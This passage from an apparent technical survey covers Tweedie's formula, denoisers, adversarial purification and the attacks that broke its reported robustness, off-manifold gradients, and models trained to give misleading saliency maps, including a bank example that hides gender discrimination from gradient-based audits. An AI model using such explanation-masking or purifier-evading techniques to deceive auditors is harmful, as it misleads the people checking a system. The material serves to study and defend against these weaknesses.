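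For example, let the clean values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, and let the noise have variance 1. The recorded values then have variance 5, so log p(x) is −x²/10 plus a constant, and its gradient is −x/5. For an observation of 3, the gradient is −0.6 and the estimate is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. This estimate minimizes the expected squared error, but only reduces it from 1 to 0.8.

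*Variational Flow Models* (2024) gives a short proof. The density p(x) is a sum over all clean values z, in which each term is the probability of z times the normal density of x around z. Differentiating a term with respect to x multiplies it by (z − x)/σ². Dividing the whole sum by p(x) turns it into an average over the clean values that could have produced x, so

∇log p(x) = (E[z | x] − x)/σ².

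Rearranging this gives the formula. As *Tweedie Calculus* (2026) emphasises, a user can estimate p from the recorded values alone, without first working out how the clean values are distributed. The formula is named after M. C. K. Tweedie because the statistician Herbert Robbins credited him with it, but *A New Perspective On Denoising Based On Optimal Transport* (2023) notes that an earlier source credits the astronomer Arthur Eddington.

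The formula can correct the faulty record from earlier sections, (1, 1, 2), whose true third value was 0. Suppose only x₃ is noisy, with a noise variance of 4, and its clean values have mean 0 and variance 0.01 whatever the other inputs are. The gradient of the log density with respect to x₃ is then −2/4.01, and multiplying it by 4 gives a step that lowers x₃ by 1.995, to 0.005. The Euclidean step down the loss lowered it by only 0.095. But if the record described an unusual case whose third value really was 2, the same step would erase a correct measurement.

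The formula also doesn't correct systematic errors. If the sensor always adds 2, the recorded values cluster around 2, where the density gradient is zero, so the formula leaves them unchanged. The formula also depends on the shape of the noise. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) generalizes it to other kinds of noise, for which the density gradient no longer gives the average clean value directly. For Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often than Gaussian noise does, the gradient shows only how much more likely the clean value is to lie above x than below it.

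Even when the assumptions hold, the average may not be a realistic value. If every clean value is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and the noise variance is 1, an observation of 0.5 gives an estimate of 1.52. Under the objective of Tresp and colleagues, which includes the density of the clean values, the estimate would be the most likely value, 2. In the normal example, both approaches give 2.4.

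### Learning the density gradient

Nobody can write down the density of photographs, but a network can learn its gradient by removing noise. A denoising autoencoder receives training examples with random noise added, and training minimises the squared error between its output and the original examples. The best possible output is therefore the average in Tweedie's formula. For an ideal network r,

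∇log p(x) = (r(x) − x)/σ².

In the normal example, this network would multiply its input by 0.8, turning 3 into 2.4. The difference of −0.6 is the density gradient times the noise variance of 1.

Vincent showed in 2011 that training one form of autoencoder to remove noise is equivalent to fitting the density gradient of the noisy data. Alain and Bengio extended the result to a much larger family of networks in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012). *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) summarises their result as showing that, with a small amount of normal noise, the difference between the output and the input is proportional to the density gradient. In practice the match is approximate, and the network's output need not correspond to the gradient of any density.

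The amount of noise also determines which density's gradient the network learns. Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* that the learned gradient approximates that of the clean data only when the noise is small. In the normal example, the gradient of the clean log-density at x = 3 is −0.75. Training with a noise variance of 1 gives −0.6, while a variance of 0.01 gives −0.748.

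Diffusion models learn the density gradient at many noise levels. To generate an image, a program starts with random noise and moves through the levels from high to low, following the learned gradient at each step and usually adding a little new noise. In the example with clean values of −2 and 2, this randomness lets each run settle near one of the two values instead of stopping between them. Many diffusion models shrink the clean image by a factor α before adding noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the version of Tweedie's formula for this case, whose right-hand side is α times the average clean image.

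Training a denoiser this way requires clean examples, which someone correcting a faulty dataset may not have. A network trained on noisy records with extra noise added learns to remove only the extra noise. However, if the extra noise is small, the network still learns the density gradient of the noisy records. If the variance of the original noise is known, multiplying the gradient by it gives the correction.

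### Likely inputs and correct predictions

The density gradient points toward more common inputs, while a step down the loss moves toward inputs for which the model's prediction would match the target. Suppose a house is recorded as 120 square metres but is actually 150. Both areas are common, so the density of areas gives little reason to change the record. A price higher than the model predicts could reveal the error through the loss, but it might also mean that the house has a good view.

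A denoiser doesn't need the target, so unlike Clearning and DenoGrad, it can also clean new inputs before the model makes a prediction.

When the target is available, a correction can use both the target and the data density. Suppose the normal example also has a model f(z) = z, a target of 2 and target noise with variance 1. Tweedie's formula, which doesn't use the target, gives 2.4. Clearning's objective, which omits the density, gives 2.5. Combining the terms for the observed input, the target and the density, as Tresp and colleagues proposed, gives 2.22.

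### Reading a classifier's logits as densities

A classifier's logits can also define a density. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, write the joint density of an input x and a class y as

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x))/Z,

where f_y is the logit of class y and Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A model of this kind is called an energy-based model, and the energy is the negative of the logit. Adding up the classes gives p(x) = Σ exp(f_k(x))/Z, and dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives the usual softmax probabilities.

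The constant Z is usually impossible to compute, but it doesn't depend on x and so disappears from the gradients:

∇log p(x | y) = ∇f_y(x)

∇log p(x) = Σₖ P(k | x)∇f_k(x).

Under this reading, the plain gradient of a logit is the density gradient for that class. The loss is −log P(y | x), so its gradient is

∇L = ∇log p(x) − ∇log p(x | y).

A step down the loss therefore moves the input toward what is typical of the recorded class and away from what is common across all classes. Together, these effects can make the input less realistic. Suppose that two equally common classes have inputs with means of 1 and −1, both with variance 1, and that an input of 3 belongs to the class centred on 1. The density gradient for that class is −2, which points toward its centre. But the loss gradient is −0.005, so a step down the loss raises the input further from the centre and makes the classifier slightly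 more certain.

Ordinary training does not make the logits match the density of the data, because it rewards only correct class probabilities. In this example, the logits −(x − 1)²/2 and −(x + 1)²/2 describe both classes correctly. The simpler logits x and −x give the same predictions, but they can't define a density over all numbers because the sum of their exponentials grows without limit. At x = 3, the gradient of the first class's logit is −2 for the quadratic logits and 1 for the linear ones.

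Grathwohl and colleagues therefore add a second training objective that fits p(x) by raising the density at real images and lowering it at images generated by the model. The program generates these images by repeatedly moving an input along the model's density gradient and adding random noise. Their classifier reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a standard network. Most of the difference came from removing batch normalisation, since a standard network without it reached 93.6%.

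Even when a model is trained to fit a density, that density may be a poor measure of how realistic an image is. Grathwohl and colleagues tested whether models trained on CIFAR-10 gave CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than pictures of house numbers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, their model scored 0.67. Glow, a generative model designed to compute densities, scored 0.05, which means it almost always gave the house numbers a higher density than the photographs.

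The density interpretation could explain why some logit gradients, used as saliency maps, look like recognisable objects. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* hypothesises that these maps are clear because the density implied by the logits is close to the true density of the class. If so, a clear map may show what would make the image more typical of its class, including features that other classes share. It would not necessarily show which features the classifier uses to tell the classes apart.

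### Adversarial purification

Adversarial purification cleans a possibly attacked input before passing it to a classifier. One approach uses the sampling steps of an energy-based model. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) notes that repeating these steps from any starting input tends to move it toward regions more probable under the model. Purification can protect an existing classifier without retraining. However, an adversarial perturbation breaks the assumptions behind Tweedie's formula because the attacker tailors it to the image and the model.

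DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced, tries to drown out the perturbation with random noise that a diffusion model can remove:

1. Add a moderate amount of normal noise to the input.
2. Run the diffusion model's denoising process from that noise level down to zero.
3. Classify the result.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. But noise also hides the content of the image, and with too much of it the denoiser may produce a picture of something else. In their tests, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as they added more noise, while accuracy on attacked images first rose and then fell.

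DiffPure's original results looked strong. On CIFAR-10, with a max-norm budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained model of the same size without extra data. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, its robust accuracy was 40.93% to 44.39%, depending on the classifier. Removing the randomness from the denoising process lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 39.86%, although accuracy on unmodified images was slightly higher. The randomness might have provided real protection or only made the attack less effective.

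### Attacks that include the cleaning step

An attacker who knows about the purifier needs the gradient of the loss through the whole system, including every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory by using the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation, but numerical errors can make the estimate inaccurate.

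Earlier purification methods had already proved weaker than reported. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine defences that adjust the input or the model during use. None was significantly better than a fixed, adversarially trained model, and four weakened the underlying classifier. One method, which cleaned images with a learned density gradient, had a reported robust accuracy of 69.71%, which Croce and colleagues reduced to 33.7%. The method also took 176 times as long as the classifier alone.

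Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, then attacked DiffPure using PGD, with gradients averaged over 20 random runs. They computed these gradients through a denoising process with fewer steps, which made ordinary backpropagation possible. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 46.84%, or to 51.13% with a larger classifier, for which Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29%. *ADBM* (2024) later reduced the figure for the larger classifier to 45.83%.

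Lee and Kim also found that purification could harm an already robust classifier. An adversarially trained network kept 69.03% accuracy on its own, but only 58.24% with moderate purification and 52.97% with more noise. Nie and colleagues had reported that combining the two defences improved robustness, but they had used the weaker attack. Accuracy may decline because the purifier gives the attacker a second network to exploit.

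Du, Hill and Cai (2026) make exact gradients practical in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* by saving only the image at each denoising step and redoing the other calculations during the backward pass. This takes about twice as long, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. Against a 1,500-step purifier based on an energy-based model, the attack reduced robust accuracy from a reported 54.9% to 6.08%.

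Measured robustness can depend heavily on whether an attack uses exact or approximate gradients. Du and colleagues measured 86.08% robust accuracy for DiffPure when they treated its cleaning step as if it did nothing in the backward pass, and 41.76% when they used exact gradients and PGD. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation works fairly well for blurring or compression, which leave an image almost unchanged, but that diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images.

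### Robustness of purification in 2025 and 2026

A random purifier can produce a correct answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next, so robust accuracy also depends on how researchers count these runs. In work presented at a leading conference in 2025, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected errors in earlier gradient calculations and cleaned each attacked image several times. The following results are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with the same budget of 8/255, although the classifiers and test images differ:

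| Evaluation | Gradient through the purifier | Requirement for a correct answer | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint estimate | One run is correct | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shorter denoising process | One run is correct | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | All ten runs are correct | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | The majority vote of ten runs is correct | 39.45% |
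| Du and colleagues | Exact | The average output of 50 runs is correct | 42.75% |

Requiring all ten runs to succeed is suitable when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If each run independently had a 10% chance of failing, at least one of ten would fail 65% of the time. Voting or averaging gives a better measure of a system that combines several runs before answering.

Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If researchers stop at the classifier's first wrong answer, they may count a chance error as a successful attack. Du and colleagues re-ran an earlier attack with a reported robust accuracy of 46.88%. When they tested 50 cleaned copies of each attacked image, robust accuracy rose to 61.57%.

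Across these results, DiffPure gives an ordinary classifier some protection against max-norm attacks, but much less than the original paper reported. The leading adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10 reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack with the same budget. On ImageNet, Du and colleagues measured 22% for DiffPure with one classifier and 34% with another, using only 100 images. The protection also depends on what the diffusion model has learned. When Du and colleagues tested a related purifier on CIFAR-10, training it on food images instead of CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy from 35.48% to 7.65%.

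Kassis and colleagues also developed a low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It limits the perturbation by a measure of visual similarity, so individual pixels can change more than in the earlier tests. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet, even with majority voting. The attack also defeated a combination of DiffPure and an adversarially trained classifier, which had a robust accuracy of 0.78%.

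Tweedie's formula suggests why smooth changes survive denoising. In the normal example, the estimate is 0.8 times the observation, so it keeps 80% of any change an attacker makes. If the clean values had a variance of only 0.01, it would keep about 1%. A denoiser therefore removes changes in directions where clean data hardly vary, but keeps most of a change that resembles ordinary variation. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together, so a smooth perturbation is harder to distinguish from the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also found that purifiers rarely restore the original image and more often smooth or redirect the perturbation.

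Kassis and colleagues add that the attacker can exploit errors in the learned density gradient. They prove that an attack through the purifier influences every denoising step and can steer the purifier toward images the classifier misclassifies. The proof doesn't establish how often this succeeds, so the measured accuracies are the stronger evidence.

Newer purifiers may do better. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion purifiers had 0.0% robust accuracy under the low-frequency attack, while its own method was substantially more robust. But later evaluation has contradicted some earlier claims of this kind. MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from noise and uses the input only as a guide, was reported to have 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues found that its evaluation had not computed the gradient through this guidance, a case of gradient masking. With the correct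 gradient, robust accuracy fell to 25.78% under majority voting.

The same problem affects simpler cleaning methods for AI agents that read web pages from screenshots. In tests on shopping pages, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found that accuracy with JPEG compression was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression, but only 8.3% when the attacker accounted for it.

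## Gradient directions along which real data do not vary

A denoiser removes most changes in directions where clean data hardly vary, but a model's input gradient can be large in those same directions. At a point on the data manifold, the tangent space consists of the directions in which an input can move slightly and still stay close to the manifold. Projecting the gradient g onto this space splits it into two perpendicular parts:

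g = g∥ + g⊥.

The on-manifold part of the gradient, g∥, describes how the model responds to changes that occur in real data, and the off-manifold part, g⊥, describes how it responds to changes that don't. In the running example, f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, if real records always have x₃ = 0, then g∥ = (2, −1, 0) and g⊥ = (0, 0, 0.5).

### Weights that training never changes

Suppose the targets in this example follow 2x₁ − x₂ exactly and training starts from random weights. For one record, the weight gradient is the error times the input, or (f(x) − y)(x₁, x₂, 0). Its third entry is always zero, so training never changes the third weight. Training therefore ends with 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ if that weight started at 0.5, and with 2x₁ − x₂ − 3x₃ if it started at −3. Both models predict every real record perfectly, including new ones, but a saliency map ranks x₃ as the least important input to the first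 model and the most important input to the second.

The same thing happens when the plane is tilted. Each weight update is a sum of multiples of inputs, so it lies in the plane that contains the inputs. If x₁ always equals x₂ and the target is 2x₁, training changes starting weights of (0.3, −0.5) to (1.4, 0.6). Both weights rise by 1.1, so their difference stays at 0.8.

If the data lie on a plane that misses the origin, such as x₃ = 1, and the model has an adjustable constant b, training can change the third weight, but the data determine only the sum of that weight and b. The weight is still arbitrary, even though it no longer has its initial value.

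Real data usually vary a little in every direction, so these weights can be learned, but only slowly. For a logistic classifier, *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) derives a training gradient for the off-manifold weights that depends on the data's offset and spread in those directions. In a linear model with squared error, uncorrelated inputs centred on zero and a learning rate of 0.1, 100 steps remove almost all of the error in the weight of an input whose standard deviation is 1, but only about 10% if the standard deviation is 0.1.

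### The same effect in neural networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the data lie in a flat subspace through the origin, and that training changes only the first layer's weights. Each hidden unit's weights then keep their initial off-subspace part. Let the network have d inputs and m hidden units, of which k are active for the input in question, and let ℓ be the number of dimensions outside the subspace. With standard initial weights, the following bounds hold with high probability when ℓ is large:

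√(kℓ/(2md)) ≤ ‖g⊥‖ ≤ √(2kℓ/(md)).

If half of the units are active and nine tenths of the dimensions lie outside the subspace, the off-manifold gradient has a length between 0.47 and 0.95. To first order, an off-manifold change of length 1 to 2 is enough to change the output by 1. This is small compared with an image of 784 values of typical size 1, which has a length of 28.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed, because the gradient may change as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore also prove that a small off-subspace perturbation can flip the predicted class. A perturbation along the same line works for every input in the subspace, although its length depends on the input and its sign on the predicted class. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) allows at most eight hidden units. Melamed and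 colleagues regard this condition as a product of their proof method rather than a real limit on the effect. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) adds that trained two-layer networks are almost linear in directions orthogonal to the data subspace, which helps gradient-based attacks.

Experiments also support the explanation in cases the proofs do not cover. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions. When the first layer started with smaller weights, off-subspace attacks needed larger changes, but attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, also reduces the off-subspace part of the weights. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.01%, less than 1% of the initial off-subspace part remains after 50,000 steps.

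Real images don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance, which leaves 5% spread over the other 2,856. The manifold is probably also curved, and Melamed and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

### How much of a gradient lies off the manifold

Measuring the two parts requires knowing the manifold, so Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, generated their own data. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and used its decoder, which turns 10 numbers into an image, to create new images. Each image has 1,024 pixels but lies on a known 10-dimensional manifold, and the decoder's derivatives give the tangent space at each point.

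Bordt and colleagues divided the length of the projected gradient by the length of the whole gradient. This ratio would be about √(10/1,024), or 0.1, for a random direction, but it averaged 0.31 for a network with more than 99% test accuracy. At a ratio of 0.31, the off-manifold part is 95% as long as the whole gradient, because the squares of the two fractions add up to 1.

The score also changed during training. It started at the random level, rose quickly in the first steps and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. High accuracy does not ensure that gradients lie in the tangent space. Bordt and colleagues construct a classification problem on which a perfectly accurate network has a gradient entirely within the tangent space for almost half of the data and orthogonal to it for almost another half.

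In a saliency map, the off-manifold part looks like noise. For the digits, Bordt and colleagues found that it consisted of seemingly unrelated positive and negative spots, while the on-manifold part often marked meaningful regions. On an image of a 3, for example, the on-manifold part was negative in the areas that would complete an 8. In 600 comparisons, people judged the on-manifold part more structured 580 times and never chose the off-manifold part. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all had larger on-manifold fractions than the plain gradient on all six datasets tested, which may partly explain why their maps look cleaner.

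A saliency map can look structured without being faithful to the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that even a random direction in the tangent space looks structured. They therefore treat alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation, and still require the map to pass tests such as weight randomisation.

They also argue that an off-manifold direction doesn't explain anything, even if the model is highly sensitive to it. This is reasonable when the aim is to understand predictions on ordinary images, but that sensitivity still matters to someone assessing the model's security.

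### Adding the same function to every logit

Logit gradients have another kind of freedom, which does not depend on where the data lie. It comes from the shift that *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* uses, which adds the same differentiable function of the input, h(x), to every logit. The probability of class i stays the same:

exp(fᵢ + h)/Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + h) = exp(fᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

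because the factor exp(h) cancels. Each logit's gradient changes by ∇h, which can be anything, but the loss gradient does not change, because its weights on the logit gradients add up to zero.

Suppose that a classifier has the logits 2x₁ for class A and −2x₁ for class B, so it ignores x₂ completely. Adding 5x₂ to both gives these results at x₁ = 0.5:

| Gradient of | Original classifier | With 5x₂ added to both logits |
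|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| Logit of B | (−2, 0) | (−2, 5) |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Loss, if A is the recorded class | (−0.48, 0) | (−0.48, 0) |

A saliency map drawn from the altered logit of A would show x₂ as the more important input. An attack or correction that follows the loss gradient would take the same steps as before, and a map of the difference between two logits would also stay the same. Adding h to a regression or forecasting model without a softmax, however, would change its predictions.

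*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, using heatmaps computed at the last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels. After the alteration, heatmaps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the image's class, while those based on the probabilities did not change.

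Even without tampering, two training runs could produce models with the same outputs but very different logit gradients, as *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes. In a linear classifier, the cause is the same as for the third weight in the running example. The usual loss updates the classes' weights by amounts that add up to zero, so the average of those weights keeps its random initial value unless something else, such as weight decay, changes it.

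Using the loss gradient leaves some ambiguity. "Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability" gives the example of adding a tiny, rapid wave, ε·sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but each gradient entry can change by up to 10. This could mislead a gradient-based attack, much like the masking described earlier. The loss gradient also includes the off-manifold part of the logit gradients, except any component shared by all the logits. In the running example, it still contains the arbitrary third weight, multiplied by the error.

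### Models with misleading explanations

Someone who controls a model can choose its off-manifold gradient. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank that uses an applicant's gender and income to decide on a loan. The model gives gender, coded as 1 or −1, a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so its gradient, (0.9, 0.1), reveals the discrimination.

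The bank now adds a column for tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score changes no decision, because this quantity is zero for every applicant. But the weights of gender, income and tax become (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), so gender hardly seems to matter when judged by the gradient. Gradient times input has the same problem, giving (0.9, 400.1, −400) for a man with an income of 1 on the scale used. These scores still add up to the correct total of 1, because the two large ones nearly cancel.

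Projecting the gradient onto the plane of possible applicants gives (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both the original and the altered model, so gender again has the largest entry. An auditor could also expose the altered model by changing the tax value alone. The trick works only while the data obey the rule exactly, since an error of 0.001 in the recorded tax would move the score by 1. A multiplier of 10 would make the model less sensitive to such errors and would still make gender the smallest entry in the gradient before projection.

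Anders and colleagues prove that any smooth classifier can be manipulated similarly when the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input space. Suppose the manifold has k dimensions and the input space has d. For any target gradient, there is another classifier that gives the same output everywhere on the manifold but has a gradient close to the target. If both gradients are rescaled so that every entry is at most 0.5 in size, the average squared difference between them is at most k/d. Agreement on the manifold fixes only k of the gradient's d components, so the others can match the target exactly.

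The proof doesn't show how to build such a network, so Anders and colleagues trained one. They started with an ordinary image classifier and trained a copy to give the same outputs on the training images while producing saliency maps in the shape of the number 42. The maps closely resembled the target on new images too, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single altered network produced the false maps for the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

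Projecting these maps onto an estimated tangent space made the original and altered networks' maps look similar again, which supports the claim that most of the manipulation was off the manifold. Anders and colleagues then trained networks to fool the projected maps and had much less success.

The main difficulty is estimating the tangent space. For handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, this was done by fitting a plane through each image's nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for this, so an autoencoder was used, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projection also can't remove a logit shift that varies along the manifold. In the earlier two-class example, if x₂ varies in the real data, the added 5x₂ remains after projection.

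### Subtracting the meaningless part for DNA

For DNA sequences, some off-manifold directions are known exactly. Models usually represent each position with four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T. An A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and a C is (0, 1, 0, 0), so the four numbers always add to 1. This rule defines a plane in the four-dimensional space, and the direction perpendicular to it is (1, 1, 1, 1). Moving in that direction raises all four numbers equally, which doesn't correspond to any change in a DNA sequence.

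*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) removes this component by subtracting the average of the four gradient entries from each of them. Suppose the gradient at a position with the letter A is (5, 4, 4, 3). The average is 4, so the corrected gradient is (1, 0, 0, −1). The original gradient makes the position look very important, but most of its size comes from the direction along which real data do not vary. The correction does not change the estimated effect of replacing A with T, which is 3 − 5 = −2 before and −1 − 1 = −2 after.

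Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters, into which they had inserted known motifs, short patterns that proteins recognise. They trained four types of network, 50 times each, to identify sequences with the right kinds of motif, then compared the attributions with the motifs' true positions. The correction consistently and substantially improved saliency maps, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and a related method.

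Cosine similarity, one of their three measures, was bound to improve. It compares the direction of the attribution with that of the correct answer, whose four values at each position add up to zero in this test. Subtracting the average removes a part of the attribution that can't match the correct answer, so a positive similarity can only rise. If the correct letter in the example above is A, the similarity at that position rises from 0.14 to 0.82. The other two measures are better evidence because they use only the score of the letter present, and the correction could have made them worse.

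Large off-plane components were common. Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient and the plane at each position:

| Angle from the plane | Share of positions | Off-plane part at that angle, as a share of the gradient's length |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30° | About 20–40% | 50% |
| More than 45° | About 10–20% | 71% |
| More than 60° | About 5–15% | 87% |

They found similar angles in networks trained on real measurements of where proteins bind to DNA. The true attributions for these data are unknown, so they used the average map of 50 networks as a substitute. The correction improved attributions more at positions with larger angles. However, averaging also cancels random off-plane components, so the correction would tend to move a map closer to this average even if the map's on-plane part were no more accurate.

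Larger random initial weights increased the off-plane gradients, in line with the results of Melamed and colleagues. Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying the correction, since it takes one line of code and rarely made a map look worse. But they add that its effect is often subtle and it doesn't remove other kinds of noise. Methods that replace one letter at a time and rerun the model don't need the correction, because they only use valid sequences.

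### An opening for attacks

An attacker who can change the inputs freely benefits from the off-manifold part of the gradient. If only 0.31 of a gradient's length lies in the tangent space, as in the digit experiment of Bordt and colleagues, an attack restricted to that space needs a change about 3.2 times as large for the same first-order effect. This advantage disappears if the system accepts only valid inputs. For example, someone who submits a DNA sequence as text can replace letters but cannot raise all four numbers that encode a position.

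*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the dimension of the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%. By one measure, the resulting images for a standard CIFAR-10 network varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10. The starting noise probably accounts for much of this variety, but the network still labelled every resulting image confidently. A second measure, which can only underestimate the number of dimensions, gave at least 500 for the generated images and about 20 for the photographs.

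If the inputs that a network confidently classifies as "cat" fill nearly all of the input space, a photograph of a dog is probably close to one of them. Salvatore and colleagues found that, across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher when such sets of confidently classified inputs had fewer dimensions. This correlation fits their explanation of adversarial examples but does not establish the cause.

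Off-manifold perturbations are less useful against a model that the attacker can't inspect. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) attributes failed transfers between models to off-manifold components specific to the model used to design the attack. Its attack suppresses these components with operations such as resizing the image. Different random initial weights would explain why the components differ even between networks trained on the same data.

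### Implausible values after correction

Correcting a record by following the off-manifold part of the gradient can produce values that never occur in real data. Suppose the record (1, 1, 0) is correct but its target is 0 instead of 1. The shortest correction lowers x₃ to −0.095 for the model with a third weight of 0.5, and raises it to 0.214 for the model with a third weight of −3. Both corrections reduce the loss to zero, but x₃ is 0 in every real record. Bordt and colleagues note that moving an image in an orthogonal direction makes it unnatural.

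Projecting the gradient before taking the step avoids this. Both models then give the correction (−0.4, 0.2, 0), which keeps x₃ at 0. The result still fits the inputs to a wrong target, but it no longer depends on the initial weights. On a curved manifold, the step would also have to be small, because the tangent space approximates the manifold only locally.

The projection does not help when the recorded value itself is off the manifold. Take the faulty record from the first section, (1, 1, 2), whose true input was (1, 1, 0) and whose target of 1 was correct. Three models that make identical predictions on real data treat it differently:

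| Third weight | Output for the faulty record | Record after the shortest correction | Distance from the true input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | (0.619, 1.190, 1.905) | 1.95 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 2) | 2 |
| −3 | −5 | (1.857, 0.571, 0.714) | 1.20 |

The third model comes closest only because its random initial weight happened to be large. The second model has no loss to correct, so a method that looks for large errors would miss the fault. Projecting the gradient would increase the distances for the first and third models to 2.05 and 3.35, because it removes the only direction that could repair x₃ and puts the whole correction into two values that were already right.

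If the record instead moves to the nearest point on the manifold, which is the true input, all three models output 1 and no error remains.

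## How adversarial training changes the gradient

The third weight in these models was arbitrary because ordinary training did not change it. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs perturbed to raise its loss, does change this weight because it penalises sensitivity in every direction, including directions along which real data do not vary.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues state the objective as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

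minimise over the weights: the average over the data of max L(x + d, y), where ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximisation is the problem the attacker solves, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. In practice, the training program perturbs each batch with PGD, then updates the weights on the perturbed inputs. With ten steps of PGD, each update takes eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

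For a small budget, the first-order expansion solves the inner problem:

max L(x + d, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ε‖∇L‖.

The norm on the right is the 1-norm for a max-norm budget and the Euclidean norm for a Euclidean one. To first order, adversarial training adds a penalty on the size of the input gradient. In the running example, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), the recorded loss is 0.5 and the input gradient has length 2.29. With a Euclidean budget of 0.1, the penalised loss is 0.73 and the true worst-case loss is 0.76.

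The two objectives differ when a regression model fits its target exactly. The loss gradient is then zero, so the first-order penalty vanishes, but an attacker can still raise the loss. For a linear model with weights w, the worst-case loss is ½ε²‖w‖². If all real records have x₃ = 0, the weights (2, −1, −3) and (2, −1, 0) fit them equally well, but at ε = 0.1 their worst-case losses are 0.07 and 0.025. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the third weight toward zero. Shrinking the other two would also lower the worst-case loss but make the predictions less accurate.

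### Penalising the gradient directly

Training with a gradient penalty is older than adversarial examples. In 1992 Drucker and Le Cun introduced double backpropagation, which minimises L + λ‖∇L‖² to help networks generalise to new data. It is called "double" because training must also compute how the input gradient changes with each weight.

Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, proposed a cheap approximation called DataGrad. For a penalty of λ times the 1-norm, it works as follows:

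1. Run backpropagation on the original input to obtain the weight gradient and the input gradient.
2. Add φ·sign(∇L) to the input, where φ is a small constant. This is the fast gradient sign attack.
3. Run backpropagation again on the perturbed input to obtain a second weight gradient.
4. Subtract the first weight gradient from the second, divide by φ and multiply by λ. The result is the penalty's contribution to the weight update.

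Adding this to the ordinary weight gradient gives

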